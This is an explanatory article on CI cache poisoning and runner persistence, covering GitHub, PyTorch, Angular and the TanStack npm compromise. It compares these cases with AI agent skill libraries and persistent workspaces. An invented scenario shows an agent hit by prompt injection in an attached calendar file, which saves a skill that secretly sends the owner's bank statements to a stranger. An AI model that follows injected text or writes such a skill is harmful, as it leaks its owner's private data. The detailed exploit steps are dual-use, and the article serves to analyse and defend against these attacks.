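# Cache poisoning and persistence across CI runs as a precedent for agent tool libraries

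## How one run leaves something behind for the next

Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of software, and often its publication too. A CI service connects to a code repository, where a project keeps its source code and the history of its changes. The service starts work when, for example, someone proposes a change or a maintainer marks a new version for release. Each execution of that work is called a run. Many projects let one run save files for later ones, and attackers have repeatedly used these files to take over a later run that had more authority than the one they started from.

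AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using software tools, now also save notes, scripts and whole working folders between tasks. How far the history of CI applies to them depends on what passes from one run to the next and who can put it there.

### Strangers' code and the release job

GitHub, which hosts code repositories, also offers a CI service called GitHub Actions. Maintainers write a workflow, a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that trigger them. An event can be a pull request (a proposed change, often from someone with no right to edit the repository), a new issue in the project's discussion list, or a time of day. A job is a series of steps, such as fetching the source, installing the packages the project depends on, compiling, and running the tests. All the steps in a job run on one machine, the runner, so each can use the files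 that earlier steps produced.

GitHub starts a new virtual machine for each job on its hosted runners, except on the smallest type of runner, which is a container on a shared virtual machine. A project can also connect its own machines as self-hosted runners, which may run successive jobs without clearing the disk between them.

A public repository invites changes from strangers. The CI service tests a change by running it, so a stranger's code may execute on the runner before any maintainer has read it closely. The same service also publishes the finished software, and the release job needs a credential to do this, such as a password for the registry from which users download packages. One repository therefore has both untrusted runs, which outsiders can trigger or influence, and trusted runs, which hold secrets or publishing rights.

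"Untrusted" applies to strangers' text as well as their code. For example, a workflow that labels every new issue runs only the maintainers' own script, but it processes text that a stranger wrote.

### What a build cache saves

A new machine has none of the project's packages, so each run has to install them again. *How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* (Hasan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reinstalling packages and rebuilding intermediate files as a common source of delay in growing projects. The usual remedy is a build cache, which saves files from one run so that later runs don't have to download or compute them again. Of the 952 repositories in the paper's sample, 266 had used a cache at some point, and these tended to be the more active and popular projects.

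To set up a cache, a maintainer chooses a path (the folder to save) and a key (the label used to save and find it). The key often includes a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) of the project's dependency list. While the list stays the same, so does the key, and each run restores the saved folder. When someone edits the list, the key changes, so the next run finds no matching entry, installs everything again, and saves the result under the new key. According to GitHub's documentation page *cache action usage*, a run can also restore an entry whose key only begins the same way, if the maintainer allows it.

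The hash covers only the list of packages, not the saved files. A matching key shows that some run saved the entry under the same list, but the files inside may not be those packages. GitHub warns that cache contents are "not signed or verified" and that a later run may execute what it extracts. GitHub removes entries that no run has accessed for more than seven days, so a bad entry in regular use can stay.

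Runs also pass on artifacts, which are files that a run uploads for later jobs or for people, such as a compiled program or a test report. A job usually fails if an artifact it needs is missing, but a missing cache entry only makes the job slower, so people can easily forget that the cache is an input to the release.

### What an agent keeps

An agent also works in runs. It receives a task, and the model picks an action, such as opening a page, editing a file or running a program. It then reads the result and picks the next action until the task is done. By default, little survives the run. In the hosted service described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session of an agent built on Claude models starts with a fresh context, and what the agent built up is lost when the session ends.

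That is wasteful if the agent will face the same kind of task tomorrow, which is why there is interest in skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later, written as code, ordinary-language instructions or both. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes the usual package as a guidance file with a description and a workflow, sometimes accompanied by scripts and reference documents. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the model always receives each installed skill's name and description, and the agent opens the full instructions only when a request matches the description. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and receives the output without having to pass the script's code through the model.

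A skill library is the store from which an agent retrieves its skills, and some agents also write to it. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how self-evolving coding agents do this, using their experience of earlier tasks to write skills. For each task, the agent retrieves the stored skills whose descriptions are most similar to the task, then either reuses one or writes a new one and stores it for future tasks.

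*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a Minecraft-playing agent with a library of programs. The agent indexed each program by a numerical representation of its description and retrieved the five closest matches for each new task. It added a program to the library after a separate call to the model confirmed that the program did its job. The agent with its library progressed faster than earlier agents.

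Li points out that a system that writes to a store as well as reading from it changes the store that future agents will read. A sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs programs, does not by itself control that store. *SoK* (2026) proposes a seven-stage life cycle for agent skills, in which sandboxing and permission limits belong to the execution stage and storage is a separate stage.

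Skills are often only one part of what stays behind. A persistent workspace is a file system that remains in place between an agent's tasks. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists what the personal agent OpenClaw keeps in its workspace:

- operating instructions and a description of the agent's persona, which it loads at the start of every session
- a file on the user's preferences and current projects
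- a log for each day, with the advice to read today's and yesterday's when a session begins
- an optional file of long-term memory
- an optional folder of skills, which take precedence over skills of the same name from elsewhere

OpenClaw keeps credentials in a separate folder from the workspace, which protects them if the owner copies or backs up the workspace. But the agent that reads the notes can still have access to the owner's accounts.

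### Three conditions for a cross-run channel

A cross-run channel is a store that one run can write and that a later run reads and acts on. An outsider can use it to reach a trusted run when three conditions hold together:

1. An untrusted run can write to the store.
2. A trusted run reads from the store.
3. The trusted run acts on the content without checking who wrote it.

In an invented example, a small library for reading calendar files uses a CI service that gives every job a new machine but keeps one cache for the whole repository. A stranger opens a pull request. The cache has no entry for the current list of dependencies, so the test job installs the packages, including a tool that bundles files for release. The job then runs the stranger's code, which quietly alters the bundling tool. When the job ends, it saves the package folder, including the altered tool, to the cache, and the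 service destroys the machine.

The maintainer rejects the proposed change and publishes a new version three days later. The list of dependencies has not changed, so the release job computes the same key, restores the folder and runs the altered tool with access to the registry password. Users can now receive a tampered package even though nobody altered its source code. Cache poisoning means saving a harmful entry that a later run restores as if it were genuine.

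Removing any one of the conditions would have stopped it.

One defense is to stop the test job from writing to the cache that the release job reads, and GitHub applies this rule in its own service. Only a re-run of the same pull request can restore an entry that an ordinary pull-request run saved. Runs triggered by certain other events open to outsiders, such as a comment on an issue, can read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Tests stay fast because they can still restore what trusted runs saved. But if a flaw in a trusted workflow lets an outsider run code inside it, the outsider can write to the cache through that workflow, so GitHub advises projects to harden every workflow that has write access.

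If the release job never reads the cache, it downloads the packages itself. The release takes a little longer but doesn't use the poisoned entry. Other test jobs might still restore that entry, but they have no registry password to steal.

The last option is to leave write and read access unchanged and add a check. Before restoring an entry, the release job requires a signed record of which run saved it, and rejects any entry saved by a pull request run. The altered tool stays in the store, but the job never executes it.

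The three conditions describe only one route, so none of this protects the project against a thief who gets the registry password some other way. The conditions also cover more than caches. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry guideline on protecting software from tampering, gives the example of a build that replaces a standard compiling tool on a machine that the next build uses. There the store is the machine's own disk, and a clean machine for each build solves the problem, but in the invented case every job already had a clean machine. SLSA's specification has separate rules for the two situations. Each build must get an ephemeral environment, one created for that build alone, and no build may put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The test of the cache rule is that a build's output must be identical with or without the cache.

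### Monday's stranger and Tuesday's accounts

The same maintainer might have an agent that both answers strangers' questions about the library and keeps the project's accounts. Each task gets a new sandbox, but a workspace with notes and skills carries over from one task to the next.

On Monday a stranger asks an agent for help with a calendar file that will not open, and attaches it. The file contains text written to make the agent follow the stranger's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The attack works, and the agent saves a new skill described as a tool for reading bank statements. The skill's script also sends the stranger a copy of whatever it reads. The agent then correctly answers the question about the calendar file, and the sandbox is deleted.

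On Tuesday the maintainer asks the agent to reconcile the month's accounts. The agent finds a skill with a fitting description and runs the script on the bank statements, even though the stranger left long ago and sent nothing that day.

The same three conditions hold here as for the cache. A task under a stranger's influence wrote to the workspace, a task with access to the accounts read from it, and the agent ran the skill without checking where it came from. Even without a skill, a misleading sentence in Monday's log reaches Tuesday's task if the agent follows OpenClaw's advice and starts the day by reading the previous day's log.

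Existing products have settings that can remove the first condition. OpenClaw can give sessions other than the owner's main one a separate sandbox workspace. Anthropic lets a developer attach a memory store (a set of documents that persists between sessions) with read-only access, although the default is read and write. Running Tuesday's task without the shared library removes the second condition, but the agent then can't use any useful skills it had saved there.

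Checking authorship is harder for agent skills than for CI caches. In the CI case, it was enough to know that the entry came from a pull request. Here the same agent, working for the same owner, wrote the skill and later ran it, so the skill would pass a check that looked only at which agent wrote it. The record has to identify Monday's task and show that it involved a stranger's file. Anthropic's memory stores provide some of this by keeping a history that attributes each of an agent's changes to a session. But the history protects later runs only if something checks it before the agent acts.

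It is still disputed whether skill libraries and persistent workspaces let one run affect later ones in the same way a build cache does, and whether giving every run a fresh environment solves the problem. Some argue that fresh machines are enough, because whatever a harmful run changes disappears with its machine. Others respond that stores such as caches outlive machines, so a poisoned entry passes from one clean machine to the next. A third view is that a skill library is such a store and needs the rules that CI services learned to apply to caches. Some researchers also hold that agents add a danger of their own, self-poisoning, in which an agent reads harmful material and then writes a harmful skill into its own library.

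## The case for a fresh machine for every run

A maintainer who destroys the machine after every run doesn't have to find anything harmful on it first, or even suspect the run. A scanner catches only the attacks it recognizes, and a human reviewer can miss a change that looks like routine maintenance. Deletion works equally well on an altered compiler, a hidden program and an attack that nobody has described yet.

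Suppose the calendar library from the earlier example ran all its CI jobs on one computer in the maintainer's office. A stranger's pull request could start a program there that kept running after the tests ended. When the release job ran on the same computer three days later, the program could copy the registry password from it. If each job ran on a new machine, the stranger's program would disappear when the test job ended. To get the password, the stranger would need to get code into the release job itself, which is much harder for someone who can only trigger tests.

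According to GitHub's security advice page, *Secure use*, there is "no way to persistently compromise" a hosted runner. GitHub gives no such guarantee for self-hosted runners, and attacks on them provide the best evidence for using a fresh machine for every run.

### What stays behind on a self-hosted runner

The owner of a self-hosted runner installs GitHub's runner application on a machine and connects it to a repository. According to the security researcher Adnan Khan in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, the default setup steps produce a non-ephemeral runner. After finishing a job, the application waits for the next one on the same machine.

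On a reused machine, a program that one job starts in the background can still be running when the next job arrives. The runner application normally stops leftover programs at the end of a job, but it recognizes them by a label, and a job can change the label on its own programs, as Pellitteri and Lo Prete (2026) explain in *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors*. Changes to files also persist, so if a job replaces the compiler, later jobs use the replacement.

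A program left running by an earlier job can read a later job's credentials. While a job runs, its secrets can be stored in the runner's temporary folder, and its access token in a settings file beside the source code. Even if these are deleted when the job ends, the leftover program has had time to read them. The machine may also hold its owner's keys to other systems.

When Khan did his research in 2023, any workflow in a public repository could by default use an attached self-hosted runner, even if the trigger was a pull request from a stranger's fork. The pull request could also edit the workflow file to move a job from a hosted machine to a self-hosted one. A maintainer had to approve the run if the pull request's author was new to the project, but by default anyone with one accepted change could skip that step.

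### A typo fix in GitHub's own repository

From February to July 2023, GitHub itself had non-ephemeral runners attached to a public repository, runner-images, which holds the source code for the disk images it uses to create hosted runners.

On July 18 Khan proposed a one-character typo fix. The maintainers merged it two days later, which made him a contributor. On July 21, shortly before the scheduled nightly build, he opened a second pull request that turned a routine style check into a job on the self-hosted machines. The job installed another copy of GitHub's runner application and connected it to a private repository that Khan controlled. He chose this program because he knew the machines could connect to GitHub.

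When the nightly build began, Khan used his runner to read the build's access token, which had permission to write to the repository. He used the token to delete the logs of his own runs. He also copied administrator credentials for the private cloud that GitHub used to build macOS images. GitHub had not detected the installation when Khan reported it the next day.

An attacker with the same token could have changed code on the main branch, such as a web address from which the image build downloads a program. GitHub released new images every week and the code changed quickly, so Khan thinks the change would probably have gone unnoticed until the image was in use. The token and the credentials were stolen, but Khan didn't try this further attack, and he acknowledges that only GitHub knows whether another safeguard would have stopped a harmful image.

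GitHub made its first fixes on July 25, three days after the report, and Khan removed his runners the next day. In November GitHub closed the case and paid him $20,000.

If GitHub had destroyed each machine after one job, the machine that ran the altered style check would have been gone before the nightly build started. Even limited cleaning can be enough to remove an attacker. During the attack, Khan mistakenly put his runner on the Linux machine inside the folder that held the project's source code. The nightly build routinely cleared that folder, which ended his access to the machine even though nobody at GitHub had noticed him. His program would have survived outside that folder.

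The case also exposes a weakness in the fresh-machine view. Each hosted runner is a new copy of an image, so if an attacker had altered the image, every new machine would have started with that change. Destroying the machine after a run would not have removed the alteration from the image.

### From one PyTorch machine to the release credentials

Khan and a colleague, John Stawinski, then looked for the same weakness in other projects, including PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning framework. They reported the PyTorch flaw in August 2023 and described it publicly in January 2024.

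They again began by fixing a typo, this time in a documentation file, and became contributors when PyTorch accepted the fix. They then opened a draft pull request whose workflow installed their own runner on three of PyTorch's self-hosted machines. The runners stayed on the machines after the workflow ended. PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour, so jobs with write access to the repository soon ran on the same machines. Each job's token expired when the job ended, but they could get another from the next job. They used one of these tokens to add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release on GitHub, and could just as easily have uploaded a harmful file for users to download.

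A weekly job held two more powerful credentials, but it ran on a GitHub-hosted machine, where the researchers had left nothing. They used a stolen token to create a new branch and added code to a script that the weekly job called. Then they started the job on that branch. The new machine ran their code, which encrypted the two credentials and wrote them to the job's log. These credentials gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organization. The researchers obtained keys that could upload PyTorch releases to Amazon's cloud storage in a similar way.

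The weekly job's fresh machine didn't protect it, because by then the attack no longer depended on anything left on a disk. But the token used to start the job came from a reused machine. PyTorch would probably have stopped the attack much earlier if it had used a fresh machine for every job, even the minor ones. If a project gives fresh machines only to its most sensitive jobs, an attacker can still steal those jobs' secrets through the others.

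Meta, which received the report through its bug bounty program, wrote in October 2023 that it considered the problem solved. The researchers disagreed, and the discussion went on until December, when Meta paid them $5,000 plus 10% for the delay. PyTorch added several layers of controls but did not adopt the remedy Khan calls the easiest, requiring approval for every outside contributor's run. He points out that an attacker can hide a harmful change in a large and otherwise useful pull request and hope that a maintainer approves it. Unlike approval, destroying the machine after each run does not depend on anyone recognizing the attack.

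### Rogue runners in the Shai-Hulud campaign

Khan and Stawinski kept their access by installing their own runners. Criminals later did the same on a large scale with Shai-Hulud, a worm (self-spreading program) that traveled through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The security company Zscaler compared two versions of the worm and found that the September 2025 version had no way to stay on a machine, while the November 2025 version used self-hosted runners to do so.

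Pellitteri and Lo Prete, threat researchers at the security company Sysdig, traced how the newer version did it. If the worm found a GitHub credential with enough permissions on an infected machine, it created a public repository under the victim's account. It then installed GitHub's official runner application in a hidden folder and registered the machine as a runner for that repository. Finally, it added a deliberately flawed workflow that could execute text from the repository's discussion posts, which let the attackers control the machine by posting there. All the traffic went to github.com, so it looked like a developer's ordinary work.

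Microsoft also observed infected containers being registered as runners and used to gather credentials. It dates the worm's files to between November 24 and December 1, 2025.

This backdoor was fairly fragile because the worm ran its runner as an ordinary process, which ended when the machine restarted. But GitHub supplies a tool that makes a runner start automatically with the machine, and an attacker who used it would keep the backdoor after a restart. Destroying the machine removes the backdoor in both cases.

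Deleting a CI container after each job removes any rogue runner installed in it. But many of the infected machines belonged to developers, who don't replace their laptops after every task. The worm also posted stolen credentials to public repositories, and these worked until their owners revoked them, even if the machine they came from no longer existed.

### What SLSA requires and GitHub recommends

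The SLSA rule on ephemeral environments belongs to the highest of the guideline's three build levels. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how a software file was made. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce that record and make its authenticity checkable, usually with a signature. Level 3 adds stronger protection against forgery and requires isolation between builds. One build must not be able to "persist or influence the build environment of a subsequent build", even when both belong to the same project, as they did at runner-images and PyTorch.

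The rule governs only the build service. SLSA explicitly allows a Level 3 build to call out to a self-hosted runner outside the service's boundary, so a project could use a compliant service and still send part of the work to a machine that nobody wipes.

GitHub now says projects should almost never use self-hosted runners with public repositories. It urges caution with private ones too, because anyone with permission to read a repository can generally copy it, open a pull request and take over the machine.

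Some organizations need their own machines, for instance to reach an internal network. For those that add and remove runners with demand, GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* recommends ephemeral runners, which GitHub removes from the list of available runners after one job. The owner still has to wipe the machine. Otherwise, it can start its next job with the old files on its disk, which is why GitHub warns about reusing hardware for ephemeral runners.

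The owner of a self-hosted runner needs both a runner that accepts only one job and a machine that starts clean. GitHub cautions that automatically destroying an ordinary self-hosted runner after each job may be less effective than its owner hopes, because nothing guarantees that the runner has received only one job. If two jobs share the machine, one may be able to read secrets that the other passes to its programs.

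Even on a fresh machine, a stranger's code runs inside the owner's network for as long as the job lasts. Khan reports that he and Stawinski later developed attacks on ephemeral self-hosted runners too. Destroying the machine also erases traces of a failure or an attack, so GitHub recommends copying the runner's logs to outside storage before relying on ephemeral runners in production.

### One sandbox per task

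The equivalent for an AI agent is a new sandbox for each task. If the harmful skill in the earlier example had existed only in Monday's sandbox, the maintainer's bank statements would have been safe on Tuesday, even if nobody had recognized the skill as harmful. This advantage may matter more for agents than for CI, because a harmful note to an agent can be an ordinary English sentence, which a malicious-code scanner is unlikely to flag.

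Agent providers already largely work this way. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes the sandboxes in Managed Agents, its hosted service for developers. Each session gets a fresh Linux container. Sessions can use the same configuration, including packages and network rules, but they share no files.

The developer can, however, attach things that last, including files, code repositories and memory stores. Anthropic mounts an attached memory store as a folder inside the sandbox and includes its location in the agent's instructions. The agent reads and writes this folder with the same tools it uses for other files. So an agent can write two files in the same way, but only the one in the memory folder outlasts the container and is available in the next session. Session transcripts also remain until someone deletes them, so after a container is gone, an investigator can still see what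 the agent did.

Cloud sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* says each session gets a fresh virtual machine with a new copy of the user's repository. If the agent installs a package during one session, other sessions don't get it. Skills stored only on the user's computer aren't available in the session, but skills and instruction files in the repository are, along with any skills the user has enabled on Claude's website.

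The agent can pass a skill to later sessions by adding it to the repository. It can push changes only to the branch it is working on, so sessions that start from the main branch would get the new skill only after a merge. This gives a person the chance to inspect the skill first, but a harmful one can still get through if the reviewer misses the problem.

Anthropic also keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine. A separate service adds them to the agent's requests on the way to GitHub. At runner-images, by contrast, the build's token was on the disk, where Khan's program could read it. Keeping credentials off the machine protects them during a session, which wiping the machine afterwards can't do.

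These fresh machines also start from a disk prepared earlier. A Claude Code user can write a setup script that installs tools before the agent starts. After the script's first run, Anthropic saves a copy of the disk and starts later sessions from it. The copy lasts for about seven days, unless the user changes the script or the list of permitted network hosts. Because Anthropic makes the copy before the agent begins work, a stranger who misleads the agent during a task can't alter it. But if the setup script downloaded a harmful package, that package would be present in every new session until the copy expired. Runner images carry the same risk, but here it is limited to one user's or one organization's sessions.

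Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* describes similar preparation for the agents in Cursor, a code editor. Background builds install the repositories, tools and dependencies so that agents start on a ready machine. The purpose is to save time, as with a CI cache.

Organizations can also run agents on their own machines. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a public beta in which Claude Code's cloud sessions run on infrastructure the customer operates. Customers should check what cleans the machine between sessions, since owners of self-hosted CI runners often assumed too much about the default setup.

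### Only what was on the machine

Those who recommend fresh machines accept that a fresh machine protects only against what was stored on the old one. This is why SLSA has a separate rule against cache poisoning. The same limit applies to agents. If Monday's agent saves the harmful skill in a memory store, the skill will appear in Tuesday's container when the developer attaches the store, even if Anthropic destroyed Monday's container on schedule.

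## The case that wiping the machine is not enough

GitHub destroys its hosted machines after every job but keeps caches in separate storage, and attackers have used those caches to get into release jobs. People who think wiping is not enough object that a new machine often begins by restoring and running files that an earlier machine saved. They don't dispute that fresh machines would have helped PyTorch.

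GitHub's cache had a boundary between branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and ordinary pull requests could not write across it. The boundary held, but some jobs that ran strangers' code were already on the protected side, so they could write to the cache there without crossing it.

### How a job finds its cache entry

When a job requests a cache entry, GitHub first searches the job's own branch for an entry with exactly the requested key. If it finds none, it searches for entries whose keys begin with the requested key, and then tries any fallback keys the maintainer has listed. A fallback key is typically the same key without the hash at the end. If several entries match, the job gets the newest. If nothing on that branch matches, GitHub repeats the search on the default branch, usually called main, which holds the project's official code.

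The fallback saves time. After someone updates one package out of three hundred, a job can restore the old folder and download only the package that changed. But the job then uses an entry that an earlier run saved for a different list of packages.

GitHub limits which branches can share cache entries. A job can restore entries saved by its own branch or the default branch, and a pull request's job can also restore entries from the branch it would merge into. A job can't restore entries from a sibling branch or from a branch created from its own. So jobs on main can't restore an entry saved on a side branch, but every branch in the repository can use one saved on main.

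Letting new branches read main's cache speeds up builds, because a new branch usually has the same dependencies as main and can use main's entry instead of saving its own copy. It also makes main's cache the most valuable one to poison, because both the release job and the scheduled jobs that hold secrets read from it.

No job can change an existing cache entry. Its key becomes free again only when GitHub deletes the entry, either for lack of use or because the repository has exceeded its storage limit, which is 10 GB by default. When a repository exceeds the limit, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries first.

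### A read-only job that could write

GitHub doesn't let an ordinary pull request write to main's cache. But it also offers a trigger called pull_request_target, which starts a job in the context of the default branch when someone opens a pull request. Maintainers use it for chores such as adding a label or posting a comment, and it is safe as long as the job runs only the project's own code. Some workflows also fetched and built the code from the pull request, a mistake common enough that security researchers call it a "pwn request".

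Many maintainers believed they could do this safely by restricting the job. GitHub gives every job a repository token, a credential for acting on the repository, and a workflow can make the token read-only. A job with a read-only token and no secrets seemed to hold nothing worth stealing.

However, the repository token did not control access to the cache. To save an entry, the runner used a separate credential that GitHub issued to every job, whatever permissions the workflow file set. Until GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a restriction in June 2026, that credential allowed both reading and writing for every type of event. A job that could not change the project's source code could therefore still save files that the release job would later restore and run.

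### What Khan found in 2024

Adnan Khan's *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) explains why a workflow that runs a stranger's code can be dangerous even if it has a read-only token and no secrets. Khan, who had broken into GitHub's own runners the year before, noticed the problem while building a tool to find pwn requests in large numbers of repositories. He had been treating these workflows as false alarms.

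Each job supplied the key for any cache entry it saved, and GitHub's server did not check whether the key matched the contents. The server enforced only the boundary between branches, so any job in main's context could save any file under the key that a release job would look up.

The cache step also restored entries without checking that the files in the saved archive belonged in the folder named in the workflow. An entry that should have held only downloaded packages could overwrite other project files, including those that specify which programs the build runs.

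An attacker still had to get around existing entries, because no job could overwrite them. The attacker could work out the key that a pending update to the dependency list would produce and save a harmful entry under that key first, or fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries. At the time, the cache credential worked for six hours, even after the job that received it had ended, so the attacker could wait for the deletion.

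Khan reported the six-hour lifetime to GitHub. GitHub replied that the credential was working as intended and that the finding posed no significant security risk, since an attacker would have to steal the credential first. Khan conceded that the long lifetime crossed no formal security boundary but argued that it mattered in practice, because without the extra hours an attacker would have to repeat the break-in or keep a job running for a suspiciously long time.

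Khan tested the idea on Angular, Google's framework for building web applications. Angular's repository ran browser tests on every pull request in the context of the main branch, and outsiders' runs didn't need a maintainer's approval. The workflow had a read-only token, and the only known risk was theft of a password for the testing service. Google could not reproduce Khan's attack on a copy of the repository, so it let him try it on the real one.

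On March 9, 2024, Khan filled the cache and replaced his target entries with ones containing an altered project settings file. A scheduled job, which no outsider could have started, restored the file and ran his command. He had prepared the file a few days earlier, and Angular's developers had since changed the original. The mismatch broke all of the project's CI jobs, and Khan had to tell Google which entries to delete. Google paid him $1,000, a modest sum because the secrets he could reach belonged only to Angular's documentation websites.

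Other projects had more at stake. Khan found that the same method would have let an attacker alter MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, or publish harmful copies of Besu, a program for taking part in the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In one of the security company Chainguard's repositories, a carefully restricted pull request job used the same main-branch cache as a release job that could access the project's signing key.

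An attacker can also get in without a pull request, by tampering with a package that a project uses in a minor job on main. The package's code can poison the cache and reach the project's more powerful jobs from there. Khan adds that an investigator might find little afterwards, because the source code would be clean and the logs normal, GitHub would have destroyed the machine, and the poisoned entry might have expired. In that case, using a fresh machine for every run helps the attacker slightly, because it removes evidence while the cache preserves the attack.

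The weakness extends beyond GitHub's design. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) investigates cache threats in CI services generally. It traces the new attack opportunities to the sharing of cached files across trust boundaries, the same fault that Khan exploited.

### From a branch name to Angular's robot account

GitHub changed the cache several times over the next two years. Around the end of 2024, it stopped letting a job's cache credential be used to write after the job had ended, so an attacker had to finish while the job was still running. In spring 2025, it moved to a new cache service in which every key can match by its beginning, even if the maintainer has listed no fallback keys. In November 2025, it began deleting excess entries immediately instead of about once a day, which unintentionally let an attacker push out the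 genuine entries and replace them within a single run.

In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026), Khan describes returning to Angular the following month. On December 10, 2025, Angular's developers had added a small test workflow to a repository of internal tools. It only printed details about each pull request, including the contributor's branch name. But the workflow inserted that name directly into a command, so a stranger could run their own command by putting it in a branch name. The job had a read-only token and no secrets.

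Another job in the same repository ran on a schedule to update the dependencies of Angular's projects. It restored its tools from the cache and had access to a token for an account called angular-robot. Khan used the test workflow to poison the cache entries that this job would restore. The next day, the job ran his code, which sent him the token.

His demonstration stopped there because the robot account could do little in the main Angular repository beyond changing labels, so he described the rest of the attack without carrying it out. The robot regularly proposed package updates from its own copies of the code, and Angular's rules kept a reviewer's approval in place even if the robot changed the proposal afterwards. An attacker with the token could wait for an approval, swap in a harmful version of a standard component, and let the maintainers merge it. That component could then collect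 a key with administrator rights over the repository.

Google accepted the argument, classified the flaw as a supply chain compromise and paid $31,337. The payment shows that Google found the whole path believable, but the later steps depended on maintainers merging an altered proposal without reviewing it again. Khan proved only that an attacker could use the cache alone to jump from an unimportant job to one with a valuable token. Five months later, someone used the same kind of jump in a real attack and managed to publish packages.

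### TanStack, May 11, 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on the npm registry in about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, reconstructs the attack from GitHub's and npm's records.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 10, 17:16 | The attacker copies the repository of the TanStack Router library under an unrelated name, so that a search for copies is less likely to find it. |
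| May 11, 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request. Two workflows that use pull_request_target start without approval. The ordinary test workflow waits for an approval that never comes. |
| 11:11 | The attacker adds the harmful code to the pull request. A workflow that measures package sizes builds it. |
| 11:29 | The job saves a 1.1 GB entry to main's cache, under the key that the release workflow will look for. |
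| 11:31 | The attacker replaces the pull request's contents with an exact copy of main, closes it and deletes the branch. |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow. |
| 19:16 | A second merge starts a second release run, which restores the same poisoned entry. |
| 19:20 and 19:26 | Two malicious versions of each of the 42 packages reach npm. |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the packages. |
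| 21:30 | The maintainers trace the attack to the cache and delete every cache entry in all of TanStack's repositories. |

By 11:31 the pull request was closed and showed no changed files. For nearly eight hours the attack existed only as a stored archive. Then a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix, and GitHub started the release job on a hosted machine. The job restored the poisoned packages, in Linsley's words, "entirely as designed".

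TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts an upload if the workflow presents a short-lived GitHub token that proves its identity, so there was no npm password for the attacker to steal. Instead, when the build ran programs from the poisoned folder, they read this token from the runner's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The project's tests failed in both runs, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the harmful code didn't need that step.

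Trusted publishing improves on a password that never expires, but a compromised workflow can get a valid credential for every package tied to the repository. Developers discussed this drawback after the attack (InfoQ, 2026).

The person who wrote the package-size workflow anticipated part of the danger. They used one job to build the stranger's code with read-only permissions and another to post the result as a comment, and explained the separation in a note in the file. The precaution failed because the read-only setting did not cover the cache, and the build job used main's cache, which the release workflow also used.

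Linsley describes three weaknesses that the attacker needed together: a trigger that ran a stranger's code in the main branch's context, a cache shared with the release job, and a publishing token that code on the runner could read. None of them depends on anything left on a disk, so running each job on a new machine did not stop the attack.

The malicious packages searched each computer that installed them for credentials to cloud services, GitHub and npm. If the victim maintained other packages, the code tried to publish infected versions of those too. According to SLSA, the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the attack reached the company's GitHub environment, but its investigation found no unauthorized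 access to customers' production systems. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the compromise to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on May 27.

TanStack thinks it was lucky that the harmful code broke the project's tests, which made the attack conspicuous. A more careful attacker might have gone on publishing unnoticed for hours. The maintainers had no alerts of their own and learned of the attack from outsiders.

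Linsley wrote soon after the attack, when he still planned to check the job's logs to confirm that its setup step had called GitHub's cache action. He did not yet know whether the attacker had also poisoned a second set of entries. The records do show that someone saved an entry to main's cache at 11:29 under the release workflow's key. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack later switched off all its GitHub Actions caches, so its release jobs now take longer but no longer restore what other jobs have saved.

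### Valid signatures on malicious packages

According to several reports of the attack, the packages carried valid SLSA Level 3 attestations, which are signed provenance records. This seemed to count against SLSA, since Level 3 is supposed to keep builds isolated.

According to SLSA's reply, the signatures were genuine, but the service that ran the builds did not meet the Level 3 requirements for isolation. The stolen token let the attacker's code sign through the same public service that TanStack's releases normally used. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation.

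The records accurately named TanStack's repository, its release workflow on main, and a GitHub-hosted runner as the packages' origin. A user who checked that a package had the expected origin would have found nothing wrong. Level 2 helps against an impostor who publishes a lookalike package from another repository, because the impostor can't produce a record that names the real one. It didn't help here because the TanStack attacker was working inside the real repository.

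Khan had shown the same thing on a small scale in 2024. He made two signed releases of a toy program from the same source code. The code was supposed to print a standard greeting, but after he poisoned the cache, the program printed something else. Nothing in the source, the workflow or the signed record revealed the change, and people who download a program can't inspect the cache used to build it. He concluded that a release build that uses GitHub's cache can't count as Level 3.

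According to SLSA, the attack broke three Level 3 rules. One run poisoned a cache that another run used, the build could reach the identity that signs its records, and the attacker's code persisted from one build to the next through the cache. SLSA says that a service meeting Level 3 would have prevented this attack, which is true, but partly by definition, because Level 3 forbids cache poisoning. The rule specifies what a build service must guarantee and leaves most of the engineering to the service.

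Developers who move up to Level 3 also still have to trust someone. On GitHub, they currently reach it by calling a shared workflow instead of their own, so they depend on whoever controls it. SLSA also does not cover the mistake that let the TanStack attacker in, which was a trigger that ran a stranger's code in main's context.

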